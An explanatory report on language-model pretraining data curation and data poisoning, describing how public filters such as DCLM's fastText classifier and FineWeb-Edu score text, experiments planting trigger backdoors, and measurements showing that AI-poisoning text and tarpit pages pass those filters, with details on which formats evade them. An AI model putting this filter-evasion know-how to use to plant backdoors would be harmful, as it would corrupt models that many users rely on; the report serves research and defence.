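# Published Data-Filtering Recipes and the Poisoning of Language Model Training Data

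## What is a curation recipe, and what does it mean to poison training data?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each token that could come next in a passage. A token is a word or a fragment of one. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports about 2.3 trillion words and 3.1 trillion tokens in the open training corpus of the same name, so a token averages roughly three quarters of a word.

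Developers build a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, they run trillions of tokens through it and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model picks up its general knowledge in this stage, but it only continues text and is awkward to use. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using much smaller sets of example conversations along with feedback that rewards the answers its developers want. Developers often check post-training data by hand, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, but pretraining data is too large for that. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens for the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of the same name. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more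 than 30,000 years to read it.

Software has to choose which crawled pages go into a training corpus. A curation recipe is the full set of steps, models and cut-offs used to turn the raw pages into that corpus. A cut-off is the score a document must reach to be kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) says that many developers guard their recipes as trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes outside knowledge of training data as still limited and uneven. A few groups publish everything, including the small models that score documents. Anyone can download those models, including someone who wants to get harmful text through the filter.

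### From web page to training corpus

Suppose a page on a hobby site explains how to adjust a bicycle's gears, with readers' comments underneath. A crawler has to fetch the page before it can become training data, so the page is excluded if the site blocks crawlers. Some companies run their own crawlers, but most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007.

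The next step is text extraction, which removes the page's code, menus, headers and footers and leaves the article, usually with its comments. The choice of extraction tool affects how well the trained model performs. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but Penedo and colleagues found too much menu text and boilerplate in them, and models trained on freshly extracted text did better than models trained on those files.

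Language identification removes pages in languages the developers do not want. A small classifier estimates how likely a page's text is to be English, and an English-only recipe drops pages that score below a cut-off. FineWeb, the 15-trillion-token open corpus that Penedo and colleagues built at the company Hugging Face, uses a cut-off of 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the corpus's multilingual successor, reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents meet that cut-off.

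Rule-based filters then remove pages that have too little or too much text, too many symbols or repeated lines, stock spam phrases, or an address on a blocklist of adult sites. The gear guide passes unless it is only a couple of lines long.

Next, near-duplicate removal deletes all but one copy of texts that are identical or nearly identical. If a parts shop has pasted the guide into its own site under a different header, this step deletes one of the versions. But when Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once, the oldest snapshots lost as much as 90% of their text. In the 2013 snapshot they examined, the remaining tenth was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

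Quality scoring removes pages that rank low by a standard the recipe's makers have set. A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of what to prefer, scores each document. The open recipes DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both depend on such a classifier. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), who built DCLM, found in *DataComp-LM* that filtering by these models is the key to a good training set. Soldaini and colleagues use the word "quality" reluctantly, because they think these filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological" and may have little to do with how informative a page is.

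Mixing, the last step, trims any source or topic that exceeds the share the developers want. It can also repeat text. Ettinger and colleagues sort web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by quality score. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of a topic and include the top 5% seven times. A document's repeat rate is the number of times it appears in training, so a gear guide in the top tier would have a repeat rate of seven. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens in the finished mix, and academic papers, code, mathematics and encyclopedias make up the rest.

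Recipes differ in the order of these steps and in what they add. For example, *OLMo* (2024) lists a separate content filter for Dolma, which looks for toxic text. But developers who filter hard lose data on a similar scale, and Olmo 3 is a convenient case because its developers published the count at nearly every stage.

| Point in the Olmo 3 recipe | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 252.6 billion |
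| After the rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-duplicates and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty crawled documents reaches the model. A page with original text has a better chance, because the crawler often collects the same page many times and the recipe keeps only one copy.

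No step in this process checks whether the advice about the gears is right. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anti-AI in the Wild* that developers rely on the surface of a document as a guide to its content. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary web pages, but it is weaker when somebody has written fluent text to mislead.

### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

A poisoned document is one that somebody places in training data to change how the trained model behaves. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines data poisoning similarly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or altering samples. The definition depends on purpose, so a document can be poisoned even if everything in it is true, and a page of honest mistakes is bad data but not poison.

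Many poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In some of the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless backdoor that made the model switch to German when the trigger appeared in English text. Without the trigger, the model continued the text in English. If the trigger were "seven copper lanterns", most users would never type it and would notice nothing odd, but someone who included it in the middle of an English letter would get the rest of the letter in German.

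To test such a backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured how often the model switched to German when the trigger was present and how often it stayed in English when the trigger was absent. They also tried phrases that resembled the trigger, because a backdoor that also responds to a similar phrase, such as "seven copper kettles", is easier to find by accident. A backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger is hard to find by testing, since ordinary tests will almost never contain it. The switch to German stands in for more serious behaviour, such as complying with dangerous requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

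Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in their models, but in a fourth attack they tried to make a model favour one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one, for every user who asked. Such an attack affects more users than a backdoor does, but it is harder to hide.

Text that people have written or generated to obstruct AI training is already in the public archives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tracked the output of three tools that opponents of AI companies have put online. Two are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and the third serves text and code with deliberate errors. They found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, which shows that such text can get from the open web into a released corpus. This does not show any effect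 on a model, and a single page among billions probably has none.

### What the outsider controls

A threat model describes what an attacker can and cannot do. The relevant one here, from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), assumes an outsider who has the same web access as anyone else and can put text on public pages, for example in the comments under the gear guide. The outsider doesn't control the crawler, doesn't know which pages it will take, and has no access to the training code, the data or the model's weights, but can run any filtering tool that developers have released.

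Much of the earlier research gives the attacker a head start. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, like Souly and colleagues, put their poisoned documents straight into the training set and then measured what happened to the model. That is a sensible way to study the effect of poison, but it skips the recipe altogether. Graf and colleagues start one step earlier and estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that text aimed at a web page ends up in the final corpus. They write it as a product:

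P(included) = P(the outsider can post on the page) × P(crawling and extraction keep the text) × P(the filters pass it)

For reader comments, they put the three factors at 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. They got these numbers by simulation, replacing comments in archived pages with their own text and running a recipe modelled on Olmo 3's, to avoid cluttering real websites. The first factor is the share of all sampled pages on which they detected a comment system. For a comment already on a page, only the other two factors apply, so its chance is about 4%.

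Only the last factor depends on the filters, and the outsider's knowledge could make a difference there. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A narrower definition is more useful for curation recipes, in which white-box access means having the filter itself, whatever the attacker knows about the model. Someone with this access can privately score any text, as often as they like, before putting it online.

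An attacker who has only a similar filter, built by another team for the same purpose, can score texts in the same way, but how well those scores predict the developer's filtering depends on how closely the two filters agree. An attacker with no access to any filter has to guess. This attacker is worse off than the usual "black-box" attacker in the security literature, who can at least send queries to a system and see its answers, because the public cannot query a developer's curation filter. The attacker can first see that a text has passed when the developer releases the corpus, and many developers never release theirs.

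An outsider's level of access depends on the target. Everyone has white-box access to Olmo 3 because its makers have released the quality classifier along with the code and data. If a company publishes nothing, an outsider has at best a filter similar to the company's. NIST says the white-box case is worth studying even where it is unlikely in practice, because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against less informed ones.

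### Poison count and poison fraction

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in the final corpus, and the poison fraction is the share of its documents or tokens that are poisoned. The document and token shares differ when poisoned documents are longer or shorter than clean ones.

In a corpus of one million documents, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025% of the documents, or one in 4,000. In a corpus of one billion, the same 250 make up a fraction a thousand times smaller, one in four million.

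A larger training corpus makes poisoning harder if the effect on a model depends on the poison's share of the data, but gives no protection if it depends on the number of poisoned documents. Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave their attacker a fixed share, 0.1% of tokens in most experiments. At that rate, every additional trillion tokens of training data requires another billion tokens of poison, which few outsiders could supply. Souly and colleagues, however, found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes.

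Filtering can reduce the number of poisoned documents while increasing their fraction of the corpus. Suppose a recipe keeps half of the poisoned documents and a tenth of the clean ones. If a million documents include 250 poisoned ones, filtering leaves 125 in a corpus of about 100,000, so the count halves and the fraction rises fivefold. Whether this happens with real recipes depends on the survival rate, or the share of documents that pass the filter, for each kind of document. An attacker who has the right filter may be able to raise the survival rate of poisoned documents.

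The first question is whether an outsider who knows the exact filter gets more text into the corpus than one who has to guess at it. The second is whether, when a recipe discards most of the web, the poison that survives has a stronger effect than it would have had in the unfiltered crawl.

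## Which filters are published, and how do they decide what to keep?

An outsider can have white-box access only to a released filter. Two public quality classifiers are common in open recipes, one from DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) and the other from FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. Each gives a document a single score. DCLM's score measures how closely the document resembles a set of good examples, while FineWeb-Edu's predicts how a large language model would rate the document's educational value.

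### DCLM

DCLM is a competition in building training sets. Every team starts from the same pool of web text and uses the same training code, so differences between the finished models should come from the data. Li and colleagues made the pool from all the Common Crawl data collected before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. They also built their own training set from the pool, DCLM-Baseline, for other teams to try to beat.

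Their recipe starts with rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus that produced better models than three others in their tests. These rules remove pages that are not in English, come from blocked addresses, contain too much repetition, or are too short or too long. A Bloom filter, which keeps a compact record of the text it has already processed, then removes near-duplicates. Finally, the quality classifier keeps the top 10% of the remaining documents.

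| Stage of the DCLM recipe | Removed (share of the pool's documents) | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and language identification | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| Quality classifier | 12.3% | 1.4% |

The rules do most of the deleting, and one rule alone removes half the pool. The classifier removes fewer documents in total but rejects a larger share of those it scores, nine in ten compared with eight in ten for the rules. About one document in seventy passes the whole recipe. That leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, in roughly 3 billion documents according to DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, the corpus's download page.

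Li and colleagues chose the classifier by experiment. They filtered the same text in seven ways, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on each result, and averaged its scores on 22 tasks. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With no model-based filter, the average was 27.5. Keeping the pages that other pages are most likely to link to lowered the average slightly, to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful raised it to 28.6. The best result, 30.2, came from fastText, a much simpler program that looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. Li and colleagues say they could not properly measure how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

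Li and colleagues trained their fastText classifier on about 400,000 labelled documents, half of them good and half ordinary. The good documents came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and from upvoted posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The ordinary documents were a random sample of web pages that had already passed the rules.

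Earlier developers had mostly used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users link to as their good examples. But in a test with larger models, of 6.9 billion parameters, the chat-and-Reddit examples led to an average score of 41.0, against 35.7 for Wikipedia alone and 37.5 for a mixture like the one behind GPT-3. Keeping the top 15% of documents instead of the top 10% lowered the average to 39.8, and keeping the top 20% lowered it to 38.7.

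Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited value for picking training data. DCLM therefore defines quality narrowly, counting a document as good if models trained on documents like it do well on tests. A filter can do well by that standard and still let planted text through, because the tests measure what a model can do, not where its data came from.

Li and colleagues released almost everything, including the pool, the filtering code, the classifier's weights and the finished corpus. They describe the cut-off as a percentage, but the DCLM Team's release includes the classifier's score for every document in the corpus, so the lowest score gives the numerical cut-off.

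### How fastText calculates a score

Researchers at Facebook released fastText in 2016 as a quick way to sort text into categories. It is quick because it does very little. The program breaks a document into items, which in DCLM's version are its words and its pairs of neighbouring words. Every item has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learned from the labelled examples. The vector for the whole document, d, is the average of the vectors of its N items:

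d = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

The program also learns one vector for each category. Call them g for the good examples and o for ordinary web text. It multiplies each of them by the document's vector (the dot product, which gives a single number) and turns the two results into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples:

P(good) = exp(g·d) / (exp(g·d) + exp(o·d))

With only two categories, this formula simplifies. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(g·d) leaves only the difference between the two products. Because d is an average, that difference is an average as well:

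P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N and cᵢ = (g − o)·vᵢ

Each item has a contribution, cᵢ, which is the same in every document and at every position. The score depends only on m, the mean of these contributions. A document with three items whose contributions were 1, −2 and −5 would have a mean of −2 and a score of 0.12. A document a thousand times longer with the same mean would get the same score.

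A cut-off on the score is therefore a cut-off on the mean, and it can be surprisingly low. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the making of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. One stage used DCLM's classifier with a cut-off of 0.033, which the paper labels as the top 7%. A document could pass even if the classifier gave it a 97% chance of being ordinary web text. In the formula, its mean contribution had to be above about −3.4. DCLM's own cut-off keeps more documents, so it should be lower still. Such low cut-offs make sense if the score is used only for ranking, since hardly any web pages look like a chatbot's answer or a Reddit explanation.

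### What the score leaves out

Suppose the bicycle guide tells readers to turn the adjuster anticlockwise, and somebody changes the word to "clockwise". In a 400-word guide, 799 items contribute to the score, made up of 400 single words and 399 neighbouring pairs. The edit changes only three of them, the word itself and the two pairs it belongs to, so the score will probably move very little, although the advice is now wrong.

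Word order also hardly matters beyond adjacent words. Swapping two paragraphs changes only the few word pairs that span paragraph boundaries. A contradiction between the first and last paragraphs doesn't affect the score, because no item is long enough to contain both statements. The same is true of an argument that doesn't follow, or a quotation credited to the wrong person several lines later.

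The contributions mostly capture style and subject matter, so a false explanation written in the style of the good examples has the same advantage as a true one. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the DCLM score as measuring how closely a text resembles those examples, which are mainly instructions, questions and answers, with little encyclopedic or book-like prose.

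A quality classifier can give good text a low score because of its style. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples as DCLM's and looked at documents with unexpected scores. The classifier seemed to have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality, probably because the ordinary half of the training examples contained many well-written articles. The paper also judged fastText too small a model to capture the deeper coherence of symbol-heavy text. Its evidence comes from reviewing odd cases to support a rival method, so it gives no error rate. Still, the explanation for the news articles fits DCLM's design, because the ordinary examples were not chosen for being bad.

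### FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb uses rules to filter text and has no quality classifier. According to Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, the page that documents the corpus, its makers avoided filters that compare text with a "gold" source such as Wikipedia because such filters remove too much text in some dialects.

Some of these rules came from older corpora, and Penedo and colleagues worked out three more by comparing a better and a worse collection of pages from the same 2013 snapshot. They calculated over fifty statistics for each collection, looked for values that were more common in the worse one, and tested 16 possible cut-offs by training models. The three rules they kept remove a document if:

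- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines;
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three remove about 22% of tokens. Anyone can check a page against them by counting, without downloading a model.

FineWeb-Edu adds a classifier on top of the rules. To get labelled examples, Penedo and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from an early 2024 crawl for educational value. It scored each page from 0 to 5, adding points as the page met successive criteria. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

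Running such a large model over 15 trillion tokens would have been very expensive, so they trained a small one to imitate its ratings. This small model has two parts. An embedding model, a neural network that someone else had already trained to represent the content of a text, converts the page into a vector, e. A linear regression then turns the vector into a score:

score = w·e + b

Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model as it was and fitted only w and b, using 410,000 of Llama 3's ratings. The formula looks like fastText's, but the vector is quite different because an embedding model processes each word together with the words around it. The same words in another order can therefore produce another vector and another score. Scoring FineWeb this way took 6,000 hours on H100s, which are high-end AI chips, whereas fastText runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

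The filter rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept documents with a 3 or higher, so a raw score just over 2.5 was enough. The corpus's download page, Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, lists the raw and rounded scores for each document, and the lowest raw score shown there is 2.52. The filter cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, about 9% of its original size.

The classifier's F1 score was 82% on the 50,000 rated pages that Penedo and colleagues had set aside for testing. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved to be kept with the share of deserving pages that were kept. A page counted as deserving if Llama 3 had rated it 3 or higher, so the score measures how well the small classifier imitates the larger model, not whether the larger model's ratings were right.

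In a test with models of 1.7 billion parameters, the filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. It also changed the mix of subjects, so FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

A page can score well for educational value without being true, and some of the sample pages shown from the corpus are odd choices. One, which scored 3.125, introduces the "Chinese pregnancy calendar" as an ancient way to predict whether an unborn baby is a boy or a girl. The corpus also includes an astronomy meeting abstract about gamma-ray bursts, which scored 2.77, and a list of blog categories with the number of posts in each, which scored 2.64. A few examples cannot show how common such cases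 are, but the pregnancy page is written as an explanation for a general reader, and the classifier gives high scores to that kind of writing.

### Who uses the public filters

OLMo 2 is the clearest case of a model that depends on both. Of the 3.90 trillion tokens in its pretraining mix, 3.71 trillion (95%) come from DCLM-Baseline, which another team had already filtered with a classifier. Walsh and colleagues used DCLM-Baseline ready-made, and had used the same pretraining mix for an earlier model, OLMoE.

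They used the classifiers directly for mid-training, a short stage after pretraining in which the model trains on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. They filtered the DCLM web text again with the DCLM classifier, using a stricter cut-off of 0.033, and then applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier at two cut-offs.

| Filter applied to OLMo 2's web text | Share kept |
|---|---|
| DCLM classifier, cut-off 0.033 | 65.6% |
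| The same, plus a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 3 | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 2 | 20.3% |

Walsh and colleagues chose the looser FineWeb-Edu cut-off, which left 752 billion tokens of web text. In a trial on 50 billion tokens, the model trained with it averaged 75.2 on a group of multiple-choice tests, compared with 73.5 for the model trained with the stricter cut-off.

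The table also gives a rough idea of how far the two classifiers agree. About 9% of the text that passed DCLM's stricter cut-off also had a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 3 (5.8 divided by 65.6). The share is about the same in FineWeb as a whole, which was not filtered with the DCLM classifier. This suggests that a high score from one classifier doesn't predict the other's score well, though the two collections differ in other ways and the match could be partly luck. Text tested only against DCLM's filter could easily fail a recipe that uses both.

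For Olmo 3, the same institute trained its own fastText classifier, which closely resembles DCLM's. Ettinger and colleagues kept DCLM's two sources of good examples and added two large collections of chatbot conversations. For the ordinary examples, they used 30 gigabytes of DCLM text from before the quality filter.

They use its scores differently, however. DCLM applies one cut-off to the whole web, whereas Olmo 3's recipe divides documents into 20 quality tiers within each of 24 topics, which another fastText classifier assigns. The recipe therefore ranks each document against others on its topic, and a score that is high enough for one topic may be too low for another. An outsider can calculate a document's raw score but needs the rest of the collection to find its tier. Outsiders can do this for Olmo 3 because its developers released the 9-trillion-token pool, but they can't get the pool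 for a model still in preparation.

Other developers use the DCLM classifier mainly as a baseline. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) treats it as the best available filter for DCLM's own data. For a second corpus, Nemotron-CC, the paper retrains the classifier with ordinary examples from that corpus, so even a comparison of research methods may use a modified version. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) uses DCLM's pool and filtering code for its experiments.

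The company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with its first open-weight model, Beam. Beam has 501 billion parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes it far larger than the models that Li and colleagues or Penedo and colleagues trained. Reflection tested both public classifiers, found that they agreed only weakly with its own judgements of quality, and trained replacements.

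| Test of agreement with Reflection's judgements | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText | Reflection's in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked difficult pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means they agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. On this evidence, DCLM's ranking of those hundred pages was almost unrelated to Reflection's.

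The comparison somewhat favors Reflection's classifiers, because Reflection trained them on labels from the same language model that judged which ordinary pages counted as good. The public classifiers weren't trained on that model's labels. Still, Reflection's fastText model works in the same way as DCLM's and did much better, so a good part of DCLM's poor showing must come from its training examples. The further gap between Reflection's two models reflects the limits of fastText itself.

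Reflection also checked whether the better agreement led to better training. It trained models on the same English web text, ranked by different classifiers, and compared how much computation each ranking took to reach the same result. Ranking by the in-house classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as ranking by DCLM's. For the final model, Reflection kept the top nine of 20 quality tiers, or 45% of the English web text that had passed its earlier filters, a much larger share than DCLM's 10%. In Reflection's trials, the best share to keep grew with the size of the model, and a training run of more than 20 trillion tokens needs a lot of text.

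### Which crawls the filters have processed

A published filter can help an outsider only if developers apply it to pages that went online after its publication. The dates therefore matter as much as who uses the filter.

| Corpus or model | Filter | Latest web pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline and OLMo 2 | DCLM classifier; FineWeb-Edu classifier added for mid-training | Before 2023 |
| Olmo 3 | Its own classifier, with examples partly the same as DCLM's | December 2024 |
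| FineWeb-Edu, with later additions | FineWeb-Edu classifier | June 2025 |

Li and colleagues published the DCLM classifier in June 2024, at least a year and a half after the last page in their pool was collected. Nobody could have tested a page against it before getting that page into DCLM-Baseline or OLMo 2's web text. Those corpora may contain poisoned documents, but attackers could not have used white-box access to the classifier to get them in.

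Olmo 3 is a partial exception. Its developers released their classifier in late 2025, long after their last crawl, so an outsider could not have used that exact filter. But the DCLM classifier was available for the final six months of the crawls, and it would have been a plausible stand-in because the two classifiers' training examples overlap.

FineWeb-Edu is the one corpus here that seems to include pages collected after its filter was published. Hugging Face has continued to run the FineWeb recipe on new crawls, and in July 2025 it added the snapshots for January to June of that year, which brought FineWeb to 18.5 trillion tokens. The educational classifier seems to have been run on the new crawls too. *mini fineweb edu*, a small extract from the educational corpus, contains a clinic's page about blood vessels that Common Crawl collected on 12 June 2025, with a score of 3.44. One page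 in a secondary copy is thin evidence, but it suggests that the public classifier, apparently unchanged, selected pages collected about a year after its release.

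## Do the published filters separate poisoned text from clean text?

Several groups already serve AI crawlers false or meaningless text that, as far as anyone knows, isn't tuned to a particular filter. The share of this text that passes a filter is a useful baseline, since an attacker who rewrites text to suit the filter should do at least as well. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 11 Reddit threads in which people asserted that such text passes training-data filters and 16 in which people predicted that filters would remove it. They then ran text from three tools that produce it through their own reproductions of four public recipes, but did not test any company's private recipe.

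### What the three tools produce

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates new text or code every time a crawler requests a page. Website owners set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to it. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to a statement on its site that Futurism quoted soon after the launch. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, including 968 of prose and 1,003 of code. Most of the prose resembles technical documentation (41 of 50 sampled documents), and some of the rest resembles news.

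The other two tools, Nepenthes and Iocaine, are tarpits, built mainly to waste a crawler's time, so their pages count as poison only in a loose sense. Nepenthes uses a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words tended to follow the previous ones in a sample of real prose. A few words in a row look normal, but the page as a whole is meaningless. Iocaine's pages have titles, metadata, strings of words and links, but no article. The team generated 2,000 Iocaine pages and 4,000 Nepenthes pages, half of them from a generator trained on old books and half from one trained on web text.

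Documents meant to contain errors may not contain any, so three members of the team read 322 of the Poison Fountain documents. They looked for functions that don't exist, misuse of real ones, false factual claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68.0%. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for prose. Broken logic was the most common defect in both, and 41.8% of the prose documents stated an invented fact. One news item covers a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. One code sample swaps two branches, so it writes an empty value when there is data and tries to write the data when there is none.

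The three readers nearly always agreed, with a kappa of 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six language models given the same instructions matched the human labels much less well, with kappas from 0.16 to 0.57. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026. The models mostly missed defects that a reader notices only by following the whole document. The readers found no defect in nearly a third of the documents, so a filter that keeps one of those has not necessarily made a mistake.

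### How much of it passes

The four recipes are those of FineWeb, DCLM, C4, and StarCoder2. C4's is an older set of rules that researchers at Google wrote for English web text. It removes lines that don't end in punctuation and pages that contain words from a blocklist. StarCoder2's recipe is for code, and it removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits.

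For comparison, the team also ran real text through the recipes, including 1,904 raw pages from Common Crawl's 2026 snapshots, 2,000 documents from the finished FineWeb corpus, and 2,000 pieces of technical documentation from seven open-source projects.

| Text | Survives FineWeb | Survives C4 | Survives DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, generated from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
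| Nepenthes, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl, English pages only | 33.2% | 46.8% | not reported |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Finished FineWeb corpus | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

For code, StarCoder2's recipe kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain files, compared with 95.0% of raw GitHub files and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a released code corpus. The 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain and GitHub could be chance in samples of this size. Filtering also hardly changed the share of hand-checked files with defects, which was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after.

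On some automatic checks, Poison Fountain code does better than real code. Almost all of it (99.7%) is valid syntax, and only 3.0% of it refers to outside packages that the checking software could not find, compared with 10.0% for The Stack. The test assumes that somebody has uploaded the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 takes its files from there and not from web pages. Another tool already automates the uploading.

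Poison Fountain prose passes C4 about as often as English web pages do, but passes FineWeb much less often. Its pass rates are higher than those of raw web pages in all languages, at 13.0% against 8.7% for FineWeb and 50.8% against 15.3% for C4. However, only 28.1% of the raw pages are in English, and all three recipes discard the rest because of their language.

FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain prose written as documentation and only 0.3% of the genuine documentation, so its lower rate doesn't show that it detects poisoning. A single rule accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain prose. The rule comes from the recipe for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model, and requires most of the words on a page to contain a letter. Technical documentation often fails this rule because it is full of numbers and symbols.

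Poison Fountain's prose other than documentation seems to pass FineWeb quite easily. If 82% of the prose is documentation and 1.6% of that survives, about 65% of the rest must survive to bring the total to 13.0%. This estimate is rough because the 82% comes from a sample of only 50 documents, but it suggests that fake news items and similar prose pass more often than ordinary English web pages do.

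FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 prose documents that the team had checked by hand, and 23 of those 27 (85.2%) had defects. Before filtering, 69.6% had defects, so filtering did not lower the share of defective documents. But 27 documents are too few to establish that the recipe tends to keep defective ones.

### DCLM's low figure

DCLM's recipe kept only one of the 968 poisoned documents (0.1%), but this is not strong evidence of a working defence, because it also kept only 1.2% of the finished FineWeb corpus and 0.2% of real documentation. FineWeb's text has already passed similar rules, so one might expect DCLM's classifier to keep roughly the top tenth of it. The 1.2% figure suggests that the reproduction may be harsher than the original recipe.

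The team also scored the texts with DCLM's quality classifier alone. It put 42.6% of Poison Fountain prose above the cut-off, almost four times the share of real English pages from the raw crawl (11.2%). The share of real pages is close to the one in ten that DCLM's makers intended to keep, so the cut-off seems about right. In the full recipe, the rules that run before the classifier kept the Poison Fountain prose out.

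Graf and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern when they simulated planted reader comments. The general rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, the highest share of the three stages.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier did not separate poisoned text from clean text either. It gave Poison Fountain prose an average score of 1.21 for educational value and the FineWeb sample 1.14. Both averages are well below the corpus's cut-off, and they don't show how many documents in each group would reach it. But a filter that could recognise false explanations should have given the Poison Fountain prose the lower score.

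### Nonsense and page format

Tarpit pages fail the filters more often, and each recipe removes them for a different reason. FineWeb's own quality rules remove most Nepenthes pages. C4 removes them because too few lines end in punctuation, and DCLM's recipe does so with its classifier. That classifier passes the meaningless Nepenthes text at about the same rate as real English pages. Because all Nepenthes pages are in English, 2.0% of them survive the DCLM recipe, ten times the rate for the raw crawl.

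None of Iocaine's pages survived the DCLM recipe, because language identification removed 93.9% of them and the rules removed the rest. But when the team skipped those steps and scored the pages directly, DCLM's classifier put 89.7% of them above the cut-off, even though they contain almost no sentences. Because fastText makes little use of word order, a list of suitable words can score well.

A perplexity filter would catch most of the Markov text, but none of the published recipes in the test includes one. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and word-by-word nonsense is hard to predict. Once the team had removed the page code, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter. Such a filter would not help against Poison Fountain, because its prose was more predictable than real web text, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb.

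However, of the pages that Common Crawl had stored from one blogger's homemade tarpit, 69.1% passed FineWeb's filters and 63.6% passed C4's. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page format, filled it with their own Markov text, and changed one property at a time.

FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the rebuilt pages in the original format, where paragraphs end in full stops, and 16.4% without the full stops. The words were equally meaningless in both versions. FineWeb's punctuation rule is a reasonable way to remove menus and keyword lists, but it doesn't test whether the text makes sense.

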